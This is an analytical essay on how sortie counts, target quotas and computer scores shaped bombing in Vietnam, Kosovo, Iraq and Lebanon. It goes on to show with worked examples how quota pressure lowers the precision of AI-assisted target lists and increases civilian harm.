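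The wider effects were just as open to interpretation. Momyer took the lack of a major enemy attack in the spring of 1971 as proof that the bombing had worked. A year later North Vietnam invaded the South, and Gilster suggested that it might have done so because the bombing was running down its stockpiles. Each argument is plausible alone, but accepting both means counting either a quiet year or an invasion as a success for the bombing.

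The focus on trucks also drew attention away from other ways of moving supplies. North Vietnamese engineers built small dams and jetties to deepen the rivers, floated drums of fuel down them, and laid pipelines through the mountain passes. Colonel Charles Morrison, on the Seventh Air Force's staff, found people "so truck oriented" that it was hard to interest them in the rivers. Most of the trucks came from abroad. Nalty points out that North Vietnam's allies paid to replace them, and that drivers abandoned their vehicles when necessary and survived to drive again.

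### When a high sortie rate is a sound measure

For some tasks, flying often is close to being the goal. When NATO enforced a no-fly zone over Bosnia in the 1990s, a patrol that met no hostile aircraft may have done its job perfectly. A commander of an air defence patrol has good reason to ask how many hours of the day it covers.

Steady pressure on a supply route can work in a similar way. In the autumn of 1970, B-52s flew an average of 27 sorties a day, and smaller aircraft 125, against four areas where the trail entered Laos. The B-52s cratered the roads and the other aircraft hampered repairs. CHECO records two lulls in the bombing. In late November, a raid on North Vietnam temporarily took away the B-52s' escorts, and the North Vietnamese quickly repaired the roads and sent more supplies through. In early January, a missile threat kept the B-52s off the main roads in one area for almost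 two weeks, and traffic surged there too. Both lulls suggest that the bombers' regular presence mattered, though neither is a clean experiment, because the dry season was beginning during the first and supplies were rising generally during the second.

Spreading a fixed supply of bombs over more attacks, as part loads do, can still be sensible if a commander does it to shorten the gaps between attacks and not to improve a monthly return. In the same campaign, Eighth Air Force, which flew the B-52s, proposed attacking in some groups of two instead of always three. That would have raised the frequency of attacks by about half without dropping more bombs, and left repair crews less time between raids. Strategic Air Command held back approval because it first wanted to know whether two bombers could protect each other with radar jamming.

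A daily sortie total does not show gaps in coverage. Twenty-four sorties could mean one every hour, or 24 aircraft at noon and none until the next day. Planners tended to bring the day's fighters home from Laos in the late afternoon, when ground crews changed shifts. Gunships waited for darkness because they were easy to see against a pale sky. North Vietnamese convoys used the few hours in between, especially during the last Commando Hunt campaign. The longest period without an aircraft overhead would have been a better measure than the number of sorties.

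Bombing also tends to achieve more when there is fighting on the ground. Gilster draws on a RAND study of Operation Strangle, the Allied attempt in the spring of 1944 to starve the German armies in Italy of supplies by bombing roads and railways. Between mid-March and 11 May, German ammunition stocks rose from 32,750 to 37,450 tons. The Allied ground offensive then began, and by the end of May stocks had fallen to 30,550 tons, which was still no general shortage. The bombing had failed to cut off supplies, but it had made it much harder for the Germans to move men and equipment where they were needed once they had to fight, a difference that a sortie count would not have shown.

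### Five ways to respond to a shrinking list

By January 1971 American aircraft had bombed the entry areas in Laos so often that the soil had turned to powder. New craters were about a third as deep as the early ones, and road crews could clear a new road soon after a raid. More cargo entered Laos that month than in January 1970, despite the continued heavy bombing. The aircraft still had places to bomb, but each repeat raid was achieving less.

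A staff running out of good targets can stop, strike old targets again, lower the standard, add new categories or put more effort into finding new ones. Lowering the standard could mean accepting weaker evidence, less military value or more expected civilian harm. Any of the other four responses may be right in some circumstances. A second strike makes sense if the first left the target working, and a new category makes sense if it serves the commander's objective. But if headquarters watches the daily number of targets struck, stopping or searching carefully looks like poor performance because the number falls. The remaining three responses can keep it up immediately.

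It also matters why the list is short. More analysts may help if the enemy has valuable targets that nobody has found, but not if there is little worth bombing. Commando Bolt crews faced a small version of this problem when no truck came along while an aircraft was waiting. The aircraft then bombed something from a list of fixed points that the computer centre had chosen that day. This avoided a wasted trip, and crews reported secondary explosions at some of these points, but it also meant that an empty road could still lead to a strike.

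### Kosovo, 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 to stop Serbian abuses in Kosovo, and many officials expected President Slobodan Milošević to give in quickly. The allies had "no firm plans beyond a few days or weeks", according to *Airpower Made It Work* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The same magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo* reports that crews flew an average of 48 strike sorties a day in the first week, against a limited set of targets.

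Because Milošević held out and stopping would have meant accepting failure, NATO looked for more targets and added new kinds. Smith reports in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* that an initial plan with 250 targets grew into a list of 976 over the 78-day campaign, about nine additions a day. By early May, the emphasis had moved from air defences and command networks to strategic facilities in Serbia and Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*.

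The extra targets came slowly because there had been no coherent study of Serbian military vulnerabilities before the war, according to Smith, a US Air Force major. Staff therefore struggled to explain why a proposed target mattered, and allied governments took longer to approve it. It was also hard to judge whether more targets were worth striking without knowing the purpose of the strikes. On day 41 the air operations centre still complained that it had no defined policy objectives, and staff were inferring them from President Bill Clinton's public statements.

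NATO also struck targets again, sometimes needlessly because damage assessment was so slow. These needless strikes used scarce guided weapons and would have added to any count of sorties or bombs, but they had little effect on Yugoslavia. The US military used nearly 8,500 guided weapons, and another month at that rate might have emptied its stocks.

There is less evidence that NATO lowered its standard on civilian harm. Smith says NATO passed over many targets because it overestimated the likely casualties. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, complained about the targets' relevance. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, he argues that people outside the military had picked targets that were "inappropriate for bringing Milosevic to the table". He wanted to concentrate on Milošević and the ruling elite, and called the result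 "victory by happenstance more than victory by design".

Attacks on tanks and other mobile equipment again raised the problem of verifying crews' claims. Air Force Magazine (2000) reports about 3,000 strike sorties over Kosovo itself and just under 2,000 cases in which crews said they had hit a mobile target. This was few enough for a NATO team to check each mission report against other evidence, including satellite imagery. Such checks were never possible for the trucks in Laos. Searchers on the ground later found fewer wrecked tanks than NATO had claimed, and the two sides argued over whether the Yugoslav army had removed the rest. As with the missing weapons in the Mekong Delta, a missing wreck could mean either that the claim was false or that the enemy had removed the evidence.

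Milošević eventually accepted NATO's terms. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* judges that the bombing was crucial to that decision but a "suboptimal use of air power". Lengthening the target list may have helped, but the outcome doesn't show that it did.

### Afghanistan and Iraq

In Afghanistan in 2001, the shortage of targets was mostly real. Smith writes that, apart from individual leaders, there was little of strategic importance to bomb. American forces relied more on finding targets as they appeared, working with special forces and local allies on the ground. This helped remove the Taliban from power sooner than planners had expected. But staff had less time to check each target, which contributed to higher civilian casualties than expected.

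The United States had studied Iraq's military for a decade before the 2003 invasion. By 2002 it had 4,000 potential targets, sorted by type, and planners later listed more than 1,000 places not to strike. During three weeks of major combat, a team of 25 developed over 3,000 further targets and assigned over 2,000 for attack. This is probably the best case for investing early in finding targets. Still, assessment fell behind in the opening days, and air planners had little idea how much progress they were making.

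### Lebanon, 2006

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captured two Israeli soldiers. Within hours Israeli aircraft were attacking Hezbollah's rocket sites and television station, the runways at Beirut airport and the road to Damascus. The planners hoped to hurt Hezbollah, pressure the Lebanese government, recover the soldiers and strengthen deterrence. General Dan Halutz, the air force officer who led the Israeli military, assumed that achieving these objectives would take two or three days, according to Balloons to Drones' *A Low-Cost Way to Defeat Adversaries?*.

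Two days later Israeli intelligence assessed the strikes as successful. Halutz's timetable made this a natural moment to stop, but the soldiers were still captive and Hezbollah was still firing rockets, so stopping would have looked like defeat. Israel widened the bombing, including in Dahiya, the southern suburbs of Beirut where Hezbollah had its headquarters. The list of prepared targets ran down early in the war, which lasted about a month.

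The air force was running out of listed targets while Hezbollah still had rockets to fire. It did well against medium-range launchers, for which it had good intelligence, but much less well against short-range rockets, which were small, numerous and easy to hide. Adding buildings and roads to the list gave aircraft more to strike but did not solve the problem of the short-range rockets. Matthews, who interviewed Israeli officers for a study of the war, puts much of the blame on a near-total reliance on air power and on fashionable theories of warfare that the military poorly understood. A longer target list would not have fixed either problem. In *Israel's Second Lebanon War Reconsidered*, Lambeth calls the war the Israeli military's most inconclusive performance since 1948.

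Israel later put far more effort into finding targets before a war began, but it had to refill its target bank again in Gaza after October 2023.

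## What did computer-scored targeting do in Vietnam?

Air planners in South Vietnam had to choose among more than 12,000 hamlets, many of them home to part-time guerrillas who looked like everyone else. From 1970, they used computer-generated security grades, which covered almost every hamlet, as one factor in deciding where to send the coming week's bombers. Defense Secretary McNamara had ordered this Hamlet Evaluation System to measure how secure the government was keeping the population, not to pick targets, so its grades were closer to a measure of effectiveness than the body count was.

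### From 169 answers to one grade

The first version, introduced in January 1967, relied on advisers' opinions. According to NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, a guide from the US National Archives, American district advisers rated each hamlet from 1 to 5 on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. The total put the hamlet in one of five classes, from A (best) to E. A study of the April 1967 reports found that advisers were applying different standards, so the Pentagon redesigned the system. Advisers would now report facts, and a computer would grade all hamlets in the same way.

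The economists Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the calculation. Advisers and their South Vietnamese counterparts answered 169 questions about security, politics and economic life. Most of the answers fed into 19 submodels. In each submodel the computer started by treating all five grades as equally likely, then updated those probabilities with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It used tables of how likely a hamlet of each grade was to produce each answer. If $k$ runs from 1 (grade E) to 5 (grade A) and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the answers, then

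$$P(k \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) = \frac{\prod_i P(r_i \mid k)}{\sum_j \prod_i P(r_i \mid j)}, \qquad s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

Each score $s$ is the average grade, weighted by probability. The computer rounded each of the 19 scores to a whole number, then used fixed decision tables to combine them, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. Planners saw only that grade for each hamlet. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores.

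The probabilities in the tables were subjective estimates. For one submodel, field officers received a survey telling them they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Their estimates varied widely, and analysts threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest.

### Two hamlets, 2.49 and 2.51

In one submodel, the computer might give a hypothetical hamlet a 2 percent chance of being an A, 10 percent a B, 37 percent a C, 37 percent a D and 14 percent an E. Its score would be 2.49, which rounds down to 2, or D. A second hypothetical hamlet with the same probabilities, except 39 percent for C and 35 percent for D, would score 2.51, which rounds up to 3, or C. A different answer to one minor question could produce that 0.02 difference in score.

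The other submodels determine whether the gap reaches the planners. The system combines two rounded scores by averaging them and rounding down. If both hamlets score 3 on the next submodel, the first ends up with a 2 and the second with a 3. If both score 2, both end up with a 2 and the gap disappears. If the gap remains at the end, a planner sees a D hamlet and a C hamlet, with no sign that they are almost identical.

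### Why the rounding makes a fair test

The effect of bombing on an insurgency is usually hard to measure because air forces bomb places where the insurgency is already growing. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets just below and just above a rounding threshold. They found the probability tables in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair in Washington. The answers were on computer tapes that survived because lawyers subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM.

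Advisers could hardly have moved a hamlet across a threshold on purpose, because the probabilities were classified and the calculation needed a mainframe. Hamlets did not bunch on one side of the thresholds, and those on either side had similar levels of bombing and Viet Cong activity before the grades came out. The most persuasive check comes from 1969, when the computer produced grades in a trial but nobody sent them to planners. Falling below a threshold that year made no difference to later bombing. Ground operations, naval attacks and aid teams did not change at the thresholds either, so bombing is the most likely cause of any later difference.

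Once planners received the grades, hamlets just below a threshold had air or artillery strikes near homes in 5.4 percentage points more of the following quarter's months, against an average of 28 percent. Over the whole period until the Americans withdrew, the gap was 4.4 points, against an average of 26 percent. It varied by threshold:

| Threshold | Share of observations | Monthly chance of a strike just above | Monthly chance just below |
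|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 35% | about 5% | about 10% |
| B–C | 46% | about 25% | about 30% |
| C–D | 16% | about 50% | about 50% |
| D–E | 3% | about 55% | nearly 75% |

The hypothetical pair is at the threshold between grades C and D, where the grade seems to have made no difference. A pair at 3.49 and 3.51 would have fared worse.

How planners assigned sorties may help explain why a letter grade mattered. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of those in advance, against a quota of sorties. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before assigning a sortie. As the air war accelerated, the military shortened this procedure so that planners could assign more sorties. They still considered enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, but a ready-made grade was quick to use.

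### What the bombing did

The economists estimated the effect of bombing essentially by dividing the difference in later outcomes at the thresholds by the difference in bombing there. They then scaled the result to represent a hamlet going from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome, until US withdrawal | Average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
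| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 points |

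Guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so their growth suggests that bombing produced new insurgents rather than just drawing in existing ones from elsewhere. There was little sign that it scared neighbouring villages into turning against the Viet Cong. Some American strategists had also hoped that bombing would drive peasants into the cities, where the government could control them, but the study found no significant effect on hamlet populations.

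The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 5 to 49 points for the effect on guerrilla squads, and the results for attacks and civic participation are statistically weaker. Falling below a threshold raised bombing by 4.4 points, but the table gives effects for a rise of 26 points. Scaling the effects up about sixfold in this way assumes that harm increases in proportion to bombing.

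Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. A planner looking at the grades would have seen bombs falling where security was poor, as intended, but could not have told from the grades that security was poor partly because of earlier bombing.

The advisers who answered the 169 questions also supplied most of the data on outcomes. They might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity in bombed hamlets to justify the bombing, or understated it to show that the bombing was working. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other records. American ground attacks later became more common near the more heavily bombed hamlets, and in surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below the thresholds reported more Viet Cong terrorism.

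The findings apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. Planners would have bombed important targets on which they had detailed intelligence regardless of grade, and the study cannot be used to measure what those strikes achieved. Bombing was also inaccurate by later standards, with half the bombs from the commonly used F-105 landing more than 447 feet from the target. The result does not hold in every war. The economists cite a study of Chechnya in which insurgent attacks decreased in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

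The study also does not compare planners who had scores with planners who had none, so it cannot show that computer scoring led to worse choices than planners would have made without it. The damage came from bombing inhabited places on thin evidence. If officials had used the same grades to decide where to send teachers, the rounding would have been just as arbitrary, but the result would have been a teacher for one of two similar villages. Any system that turns scores into a list, including the AI systems discussed later, needs a cut-off.

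### Marines and soldiers

Dell and Querubin also compare the two sides of a boundary between military regions. The Marines, who commanded the northern region, placed small units in villages alongside local militias and built schools and clinics. The Army, to the south, relied on large raids and heavy firepower. The Army's preferred metrics were body counts, kill ratios, ammunition expended and days of large-unit operations, while the Marines tracked their work on local security and services.

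Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong and 48 points less likely to be attacked. Both gaps exceed the averages, which were 32 and 33 percent, and they rest on few villages, so their exact size is uncertain. The Viet Cong's political organisation was equally active on both sides. In surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans.

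This agrees with the bombing results, but it cannot isolate the effect of what each service counted, because strategy also changed at the boundary, as did other things such as how long officers spent in combat posts.

### Who bent the answers?

The computer calculated scores from advisers' answers, so a careless or flattering answer could change the result. David Donovan, who watched the process during a tour in Vietnam, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed the questionnaire or left it to subordinates, and inflated their answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that such inflation was typical, because scores tended to fall during the years they studied, though advisers could still have been understating a steeper fall. Inflated answers would undermine the bombing comparison only if they were more common on one side of the thresholds.

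Donovan's account concerns advisers and does not establish that their superiors ordered them to inflate anything. Officials in Washington did, however, change the formula. According to NARA, from January 1971 it gave more weight to political factors such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's underground organisation. The officials may have had good reasons, but the revision meant that a hamlet's grade could change even if conditions there had not.

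### Quotas in the Phoenix program

The pressure for numbers was explicit in the Phoenix program. With American advisers and money, South Vietnam's government used the program to coordinate its police, soldiers and intelligence services against the "Viet Cong infrastructure", the cadres who recruited, taxed and governed for the insurgents. Officials counted a cadre as "neutralized" if he or she defected or was captured or killed. According to the CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), a defence of the program written for William Colby's confirmation hearings, South Vietnamese officials set quotas because they had trouble motivating their own forces.

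In 1969 the national goal was 1,800 cadres a month. By the end of August the program had reported 12,156 against a goal of 14,400. The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* (1969) defended the goal by arguing that one set at current performance would give nobody a reason to improve. It predicted that the year's total would be within 5 percent of the goal and cited this as evidence that the goal was realistic. The final total was about 10 percent short. Even a close match would have been weak evidence, because officials could also have come close by padding their returns to meet a quota.

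Several accounts describe padded totals. Vietnam Veterans Against the War alleges that corrupt officials could easily fill their quotas by rounding up peasants. *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011) quotes a book on Phoenix that describes "statistical falsification" and captives whom the authorities counted and soon released. According to that book, a 1967–1969 scheme to encourage defections distorted the totals even more.

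The rules for counting changed too. In February 1969, after setting that year's goal, officials adopted a stricter definition of a cadre. Biter, an American official, notes in *Can We 'Neutralize' the VCI?* that the statistics no longer included part-time helpers, known as category C. From 1970 a captive counted only if sentenced to at least a year in detention.

| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Total |
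|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 15,776 |
| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 19,534 |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 22,341 |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 17,690 |
| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 6,399 |

The one-year rule stopped units from claiming credit for someone they released the next week. It also made a death easier to count than an arrest, although official policy was to favor capture because captives could supply information. The figures do not show that forces killed more people as a result. Reported killings nearly tripled in 1969, before the rule applied, and fell after 1970. The CIA's background notes for Colby called the share killed "quite low", citing 1968, when it was about 15 percent, but the share over all five years was 32 percent.

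To stop districts from filling their quotas with minor figures, officials set separate goals for senior cadres. According to Biter, the share of reported cadres who worked at district level or above rose from about 13 percent in 1968 to 24 percent in 1970, though only about a tenth of all cadres worked at those levels. The rise suggests that the separate goals worked as intended, but some of it may come from the new rules, which removed part-time helpers and people with short sentences from the total, most of them junior.

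By Biter's figures, the program claimed to have removed more than 55,000 cadres in three years, while estimates of the infrastructure's strength fell by only 10,000 to 35,000, from 85,000–100,000 to 65,000–75,000. Either the Viet Cong replaced at least 20,000 people, or many of those counted had not been cadres or had gone back to their old work, or the estimates of strength were wrong. The totals also included people who defected through other programs or died in ordinary battles, so even a perfect count would not have shown what Phoenix itself achieved.

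RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* concludes that the program still helped the war effort but did substantial political harm to the United States. *CIA's Phoenix Program Flies Again* (2009) reports that after the war, North Vietnamese officials called it "extremely destructive" at village and hamlet level. The CIA thought the best evidence came from captured documents and defectors, not from the totals. These sources described an organisation that had shrunk considerably in many areas but kept its essential leadership.

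## How does a demand for more targets change what an AI system optimizes?

A demand for more targets can change an AI system or its use in three ways. Developers can train the model on a different objective, so that it scores people and buildings differently. Users can keep the model but lower the score required to put a person or building on the target list. Or they can keep the model and the threshold but change how they use the list, for instance by sending names straight to strike planners instead of to an analyst first.

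To train a model, developers choose a numerical measure of error, called a cost function, and a program adjusts the model until the error is low. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition, and they expect Goodhart's law to matter more as AI spreads. But the measure is usually something like the share of labelled examples that the model gets wrong, and an order for a hundred more targets a day does not change that measure.

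No public evidence shows that any armed force has trained a fielded targeting model directly on throughput. That is weak reassurance, because armed forces do not publish their models' objective functions. Brumfiel (2023) reports in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that outsiders do not know exactly what data Israel's Gospel uses. Still, anyone who says that such a model learned to maximise strikes is guessing. There is better support for concerns about the threshold and the use of the list.

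### What a formula leaves out

One kind of military software does have a public objective. In the weapon-target assignment problem, which operations researchers have studied since the 1950s, a force has a stock of weapons and a list of targets and must decide which to send where. The classic version is

$$\min_x \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le w_i$$

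Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one weapon of type $i$ destroys it, $x_{ij}$ is the number of those weapons sent at it, and $w_i$ is the number in stock. The product is the chance that the target survives them all, so the sum is the expected total value of the targets that survive.

Suppose a force has three bombs. It can attack a command bunker worth 10 points, which each bomb has a 30 percent chance of destroying, or three trucks worth 1 point each, which each bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying. The formula assigns all three bombs to the bunker, because even the third adds about 1.5 points of expected value destroyed, compared with 0.9 if it were used on a truck. Now suppose headquarters asks for the largest number of targets destroyed, which amounts to setting every $V_j$ to 1. The program, still working correctly, assigns all three bombs to the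 trucks. The expected number of targets destroyed rises from 0.66 to 2.7, while the expected value destroyed falls from 6.6 points to 2.7.

The formula has no term for civilian deaths, which is the same as setting the penalty for them to zero. Suppose there is one bomb and two fuel depots, each with an 80 percent chance of destruction. One is worth 10 points and stands beside an apartment block, where the strike would kill an expected twelve people. The other is worth 9 points and stands in open desert. The formula ranks the depot beside the apartments higher, by 0.8 expected points. A penalty of only 0.07 points per expected death would reverse the ranking.

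Staffs usually handle civilian harm outside the formula, with no-strike lists or a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. These limits can block some strikes, but the formula gives no weight to harm below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 20, a strike expected to kill twelve civilians scores the same as an otherwise identical strike expected to kill none. An officer can still weigh that harm, as the legal duty to take precautions requires, but this is hard if the software shows only the highest-scoring option. A critic can find the missing term in a written formula and add it, which is much harder with a trained model.

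### Lowering the threshold

A model that screens people typically gives each person a score, and its users choose the cut-off. They can often change it, unlike planners in Vietnam, who had fixed cut-offs for hamlet grades.

In an invented population of 100,000 people, 2,000 are combatants. The combatants' scores follow a normal distribution (bell curve) with mean 2, and everyone else's follow one with mean 0. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The precision of the list is the share of people on it who are combatants.

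| Cut-off | People listed | Combatants | Others | Precision | Combatants among those the last step added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 157 | 134 | 23 | 85% | – |
| 3.0 | 449 | 317 | 132 | 71% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 1,226 | 617 | 609 | 50% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 3,230 | 1,000 | 2,230 | 31% | 19% |

The model is the same in every row. Precision falls because other people outnumber combatants 49 to 1, and each step down brings the cut-off closer to the scores that ordinary people get. The people added at each step also include a smaller share of combatants than the list as a whole. Lowering the cut-off from 2.5 to 2.0 adds 2,004 people, of whom about 19 percent are combatants.

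At the cut-off itself the odds are worse still. With these two bell curves, the odds that a person with score $x$ is a combatant are

$$\frac{2{,}000}{98{,}000}\,e^{2x-2}$$

At 3.5 that is about three to one in favour, and at 2.0 it is more than six to one against. Setting a cut-off therefore means deciding how many non-combatants to list for each additional combatant. A commander could make that decision openly and defend it, but when the cut-off is set to meet a quota, the number is whatever fills the list, and nobody has to state it. Israel's Lavender gives people a percentage score, according to the NZ Herald, so its users could lengthen a list by lowering the cut-off.

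To keep meeting the quota, the force also has to accept lower scores over time. If it strikes a hundred listed people a day and no new information changes the scores, the list at 3.5 lasts less than two days. The force has to start striking people who score below 3.0 on the fifth day and below 2.5 on the thirteenth. The daily total stays at a hundred, so it doesn't reflect this change.

A staff can also list more targets by screening more people at the same cut-off, and an officer could then truthfully say that the standard had not changed. Suppose the staff adds a second region of 100,000 people, 200 of them combatants. A cut-off of 3.0 lists about 166 people there, of whom only 19 percent are combatants, compared with 71 percent in the original region.

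Enemy action can have a similar effect. If combatants learn what the model looks for and change their habits until their mean score falls to 1.5, a cut-off of 2.5 produces a list of 926 people, of whom 34 percent are combatants. A staff that sees only the shorter list, and wants to restore its former length, will lower the cut-off when the scores have become less reliable.

### When a better model gives more of both

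One could object that armed forces buy better software to avoid this trade-off. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that a reliable system could reduce unintended casualties by sifting far more intelligence than an analyst can.

A longer target list is not by itself evidence that anyone has lowered a standard. For example, if a better model raises the combatants' mean score to 3, a cut-off of 3.0 lists about 1,132 people at 88 percent precision. That is seven times as many people as the old model listed at a cut-off of 3.5, and the precision is slightly higher.

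But commanders still have to choose how to use the improvement. With the better model, a cut-off of 2.5 lists 1,991 people with 69 percent precision, close to the old model's precision at a cut-off of 3.0. Because the list is more than four times as long and the precision is similar, the number of people wrongly on it rises from 132 to 609.

The number of real targets also limits how accurate a list can be. The example has only 2,000 combatants, so a list of 3,230 can be at most 62 percent correct, even with a perfect model. With the better model, it would be about 50 percent correct. If someone sets a quota without knowing how many real targets exist, there may not be enough of them to fill it.

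Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, "combatant" is not always a clear category, and the exact percentages depend on numbers chosen for the example. But as long as higher scores go with a higher chance of being a combatant, lowering the cut-off lowers precision. A military would have to measure how steeply precision falls for its own system, using people whose status it had established independently.

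### A lead or a target?

A list that is half wrong may still be useful. Police would welcome a list of suspects half of whom were guilty, as long as they investigated before arresting anyone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) makes this point about Gospel and Lavender, whose output could serve as a starting point, like a specialised search engine, given enough analysts to work through the recommendations. The article's concern is what happens "after the machine has had a first look".

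Suppose analysts check all 1,226 people listed at a cut-off of 2.5, passing 95 percent of the real combatants and catching 90 percent of the errors. About 647 people remain, 91 percent of them combatants. This list is both longer and more precise than the unreviewed list at the strictest cut-off in the table. If the analysts catch only 10 percent of the errors, with the same model and cut-off, 1,134 people remain and precision is 52 percent, barely better than before review.

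A quota leaves reviewers less time to check each target properly. If the team can properly check forty people a day, the list of 1,226 takes a month and the list of 3,230 takes almost three. A commander who wants a hundred a day must hire more analysts, delay strikes, or accept quicker checks. The NZ Herald describes a procedure for Gospel in which an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds those that pass to the target bank. The value of that vetting depends on how reviewers behave under pressure.

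### Why high scores disappoint

Besides judging whether a listed person is a combatant, staffs rank targets by how much a strike would achieve. That score is an estimate, because nobody can observe a strike's effects in advance.

Let $U$ be a target's true value, measured from the average, and let the score be $M = U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an error with mean zero that is independent of $U$. Both are normal. To find what a score implies about true value, look for the number $b$ that leaves $U - bM$ uncorrelated with the score:

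$$\operatorname{Cov}(U-bM,\,M)=\operatorname{Var}(U)-b\,\big[\operatorname{Var}(U)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)\big]=0$$

For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence. The average of $U-bM$ is then zero whatever the score, which gives

$$E[U \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(U)}{\operatorname{Var}(U)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the fraction is one half, so a target that scores 4 points above average is really worth 2 points above average, on average. This happens even if nobody cheats, because targets at the top of a ranking tend to be those whose errors were positive. A staff that adds up the scores of the targets it struck will therefore overstate what the campaign achieved, and by more points the higher the scores were.

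If every score is equally noisy, correcting for the noise shrinks all the scores by the same fraction and leaves their order unchanged. Haste can change the order by making some scores noisier than others. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A carefully researched target folder with error variance 0.25 scores 2, so its expected value is 1.6. A rushed folder with error variance 3 scores 4, so its expected value is 1, yet ranking by raw score puts it first. A demand for speed can therefore let weak targets in at the bottom of the list, and may also move badly researched ones to the top.

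Extreme errors can also be more common than a bell curve predicts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same set-up, a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error, and examines how well the measure tracks the goal among only the top-scoring options. If the errors are normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected value of the goal eventually levels off, so choosing even higher scores doesn't help but does no harm. If the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme errors far more common, and have a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation becomes negative and choosing higher scores makes the outcome worse.

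Suppose a database holds 100,000 buildings whose military value is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The scores are almost exact, except that one record in a thousand has been mistakenly merged with another building's, which adds 20 points to its score. The 100 highest-scoring buildings are then all clerical errors, worth 5 on average, the same as a random selection. The top 1,000 include those 100 errors and 900 buildings worth nearly 10 each. In this case, being more selective lowers the average value of the buildings chosen.

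El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that when errors have thick tails and the correlation between measure and goal is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share of the options than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counter-productive. That threshold is nearly half of the options for a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 percent for 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 percent without this risk would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies to only one class of errors, and nobody outside a military knows which class its targeting scores belong to.

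This result is not a direct argument against quotas, because a quota lowers the cut-off and so makes selection less extreme. The thick-tail problem is worst for a commander who screens a million records to find the best hundred. Fast software makes it easier both to fill a quota and to screen that many records. Lowering the volume would help with the weak entries at the bottom of the list, but only checking the underlying records would catch the clerical errors at the top.

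### Where the effort goes

The people who build and run a targeting system have limited time, and what headquarters counts affects how they spend it. The standard treatment of this problem is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. It focuses on tasks that compete for the same hours, whereas in the simple model of Colombian officers above, effort on one task did not make the other harder.

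In a stripped-down version, an engineer spends $t_1$ hours making the system find more candidates and $t_2$ hours testing how often it is wrong. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the rewards per hour for each, the engineer maximises

$$s_1t_1+s_2t_2-c(t_1+t_2)$$

where $c$ is the burden of the total hours worked. An hour is equally tiring either way, so all the time goes to whichever task pays more. New candidates are easy to count. Errors avoided are not, so $s_2$ is close to zero, and even a small bonus for candidates takes every hour away from testing. With no bonus for either, an engineer who is willing to put in a normal day has no reason to prefer one task and may as well divide the time as the job requires. This is how Holmström and Milgrom explain why employers often pay a flat salary for work that they could partly measure.

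Real engineers care about doing the job properly, which works like a private reward for testing, so the shift should be less complete. Evidence from outside the military suggests it can still be large. Thomas and Uminsky recount Bevan and Hood's study of English hospitals in the 2000s, which faced targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room. Some made patients wait in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been.

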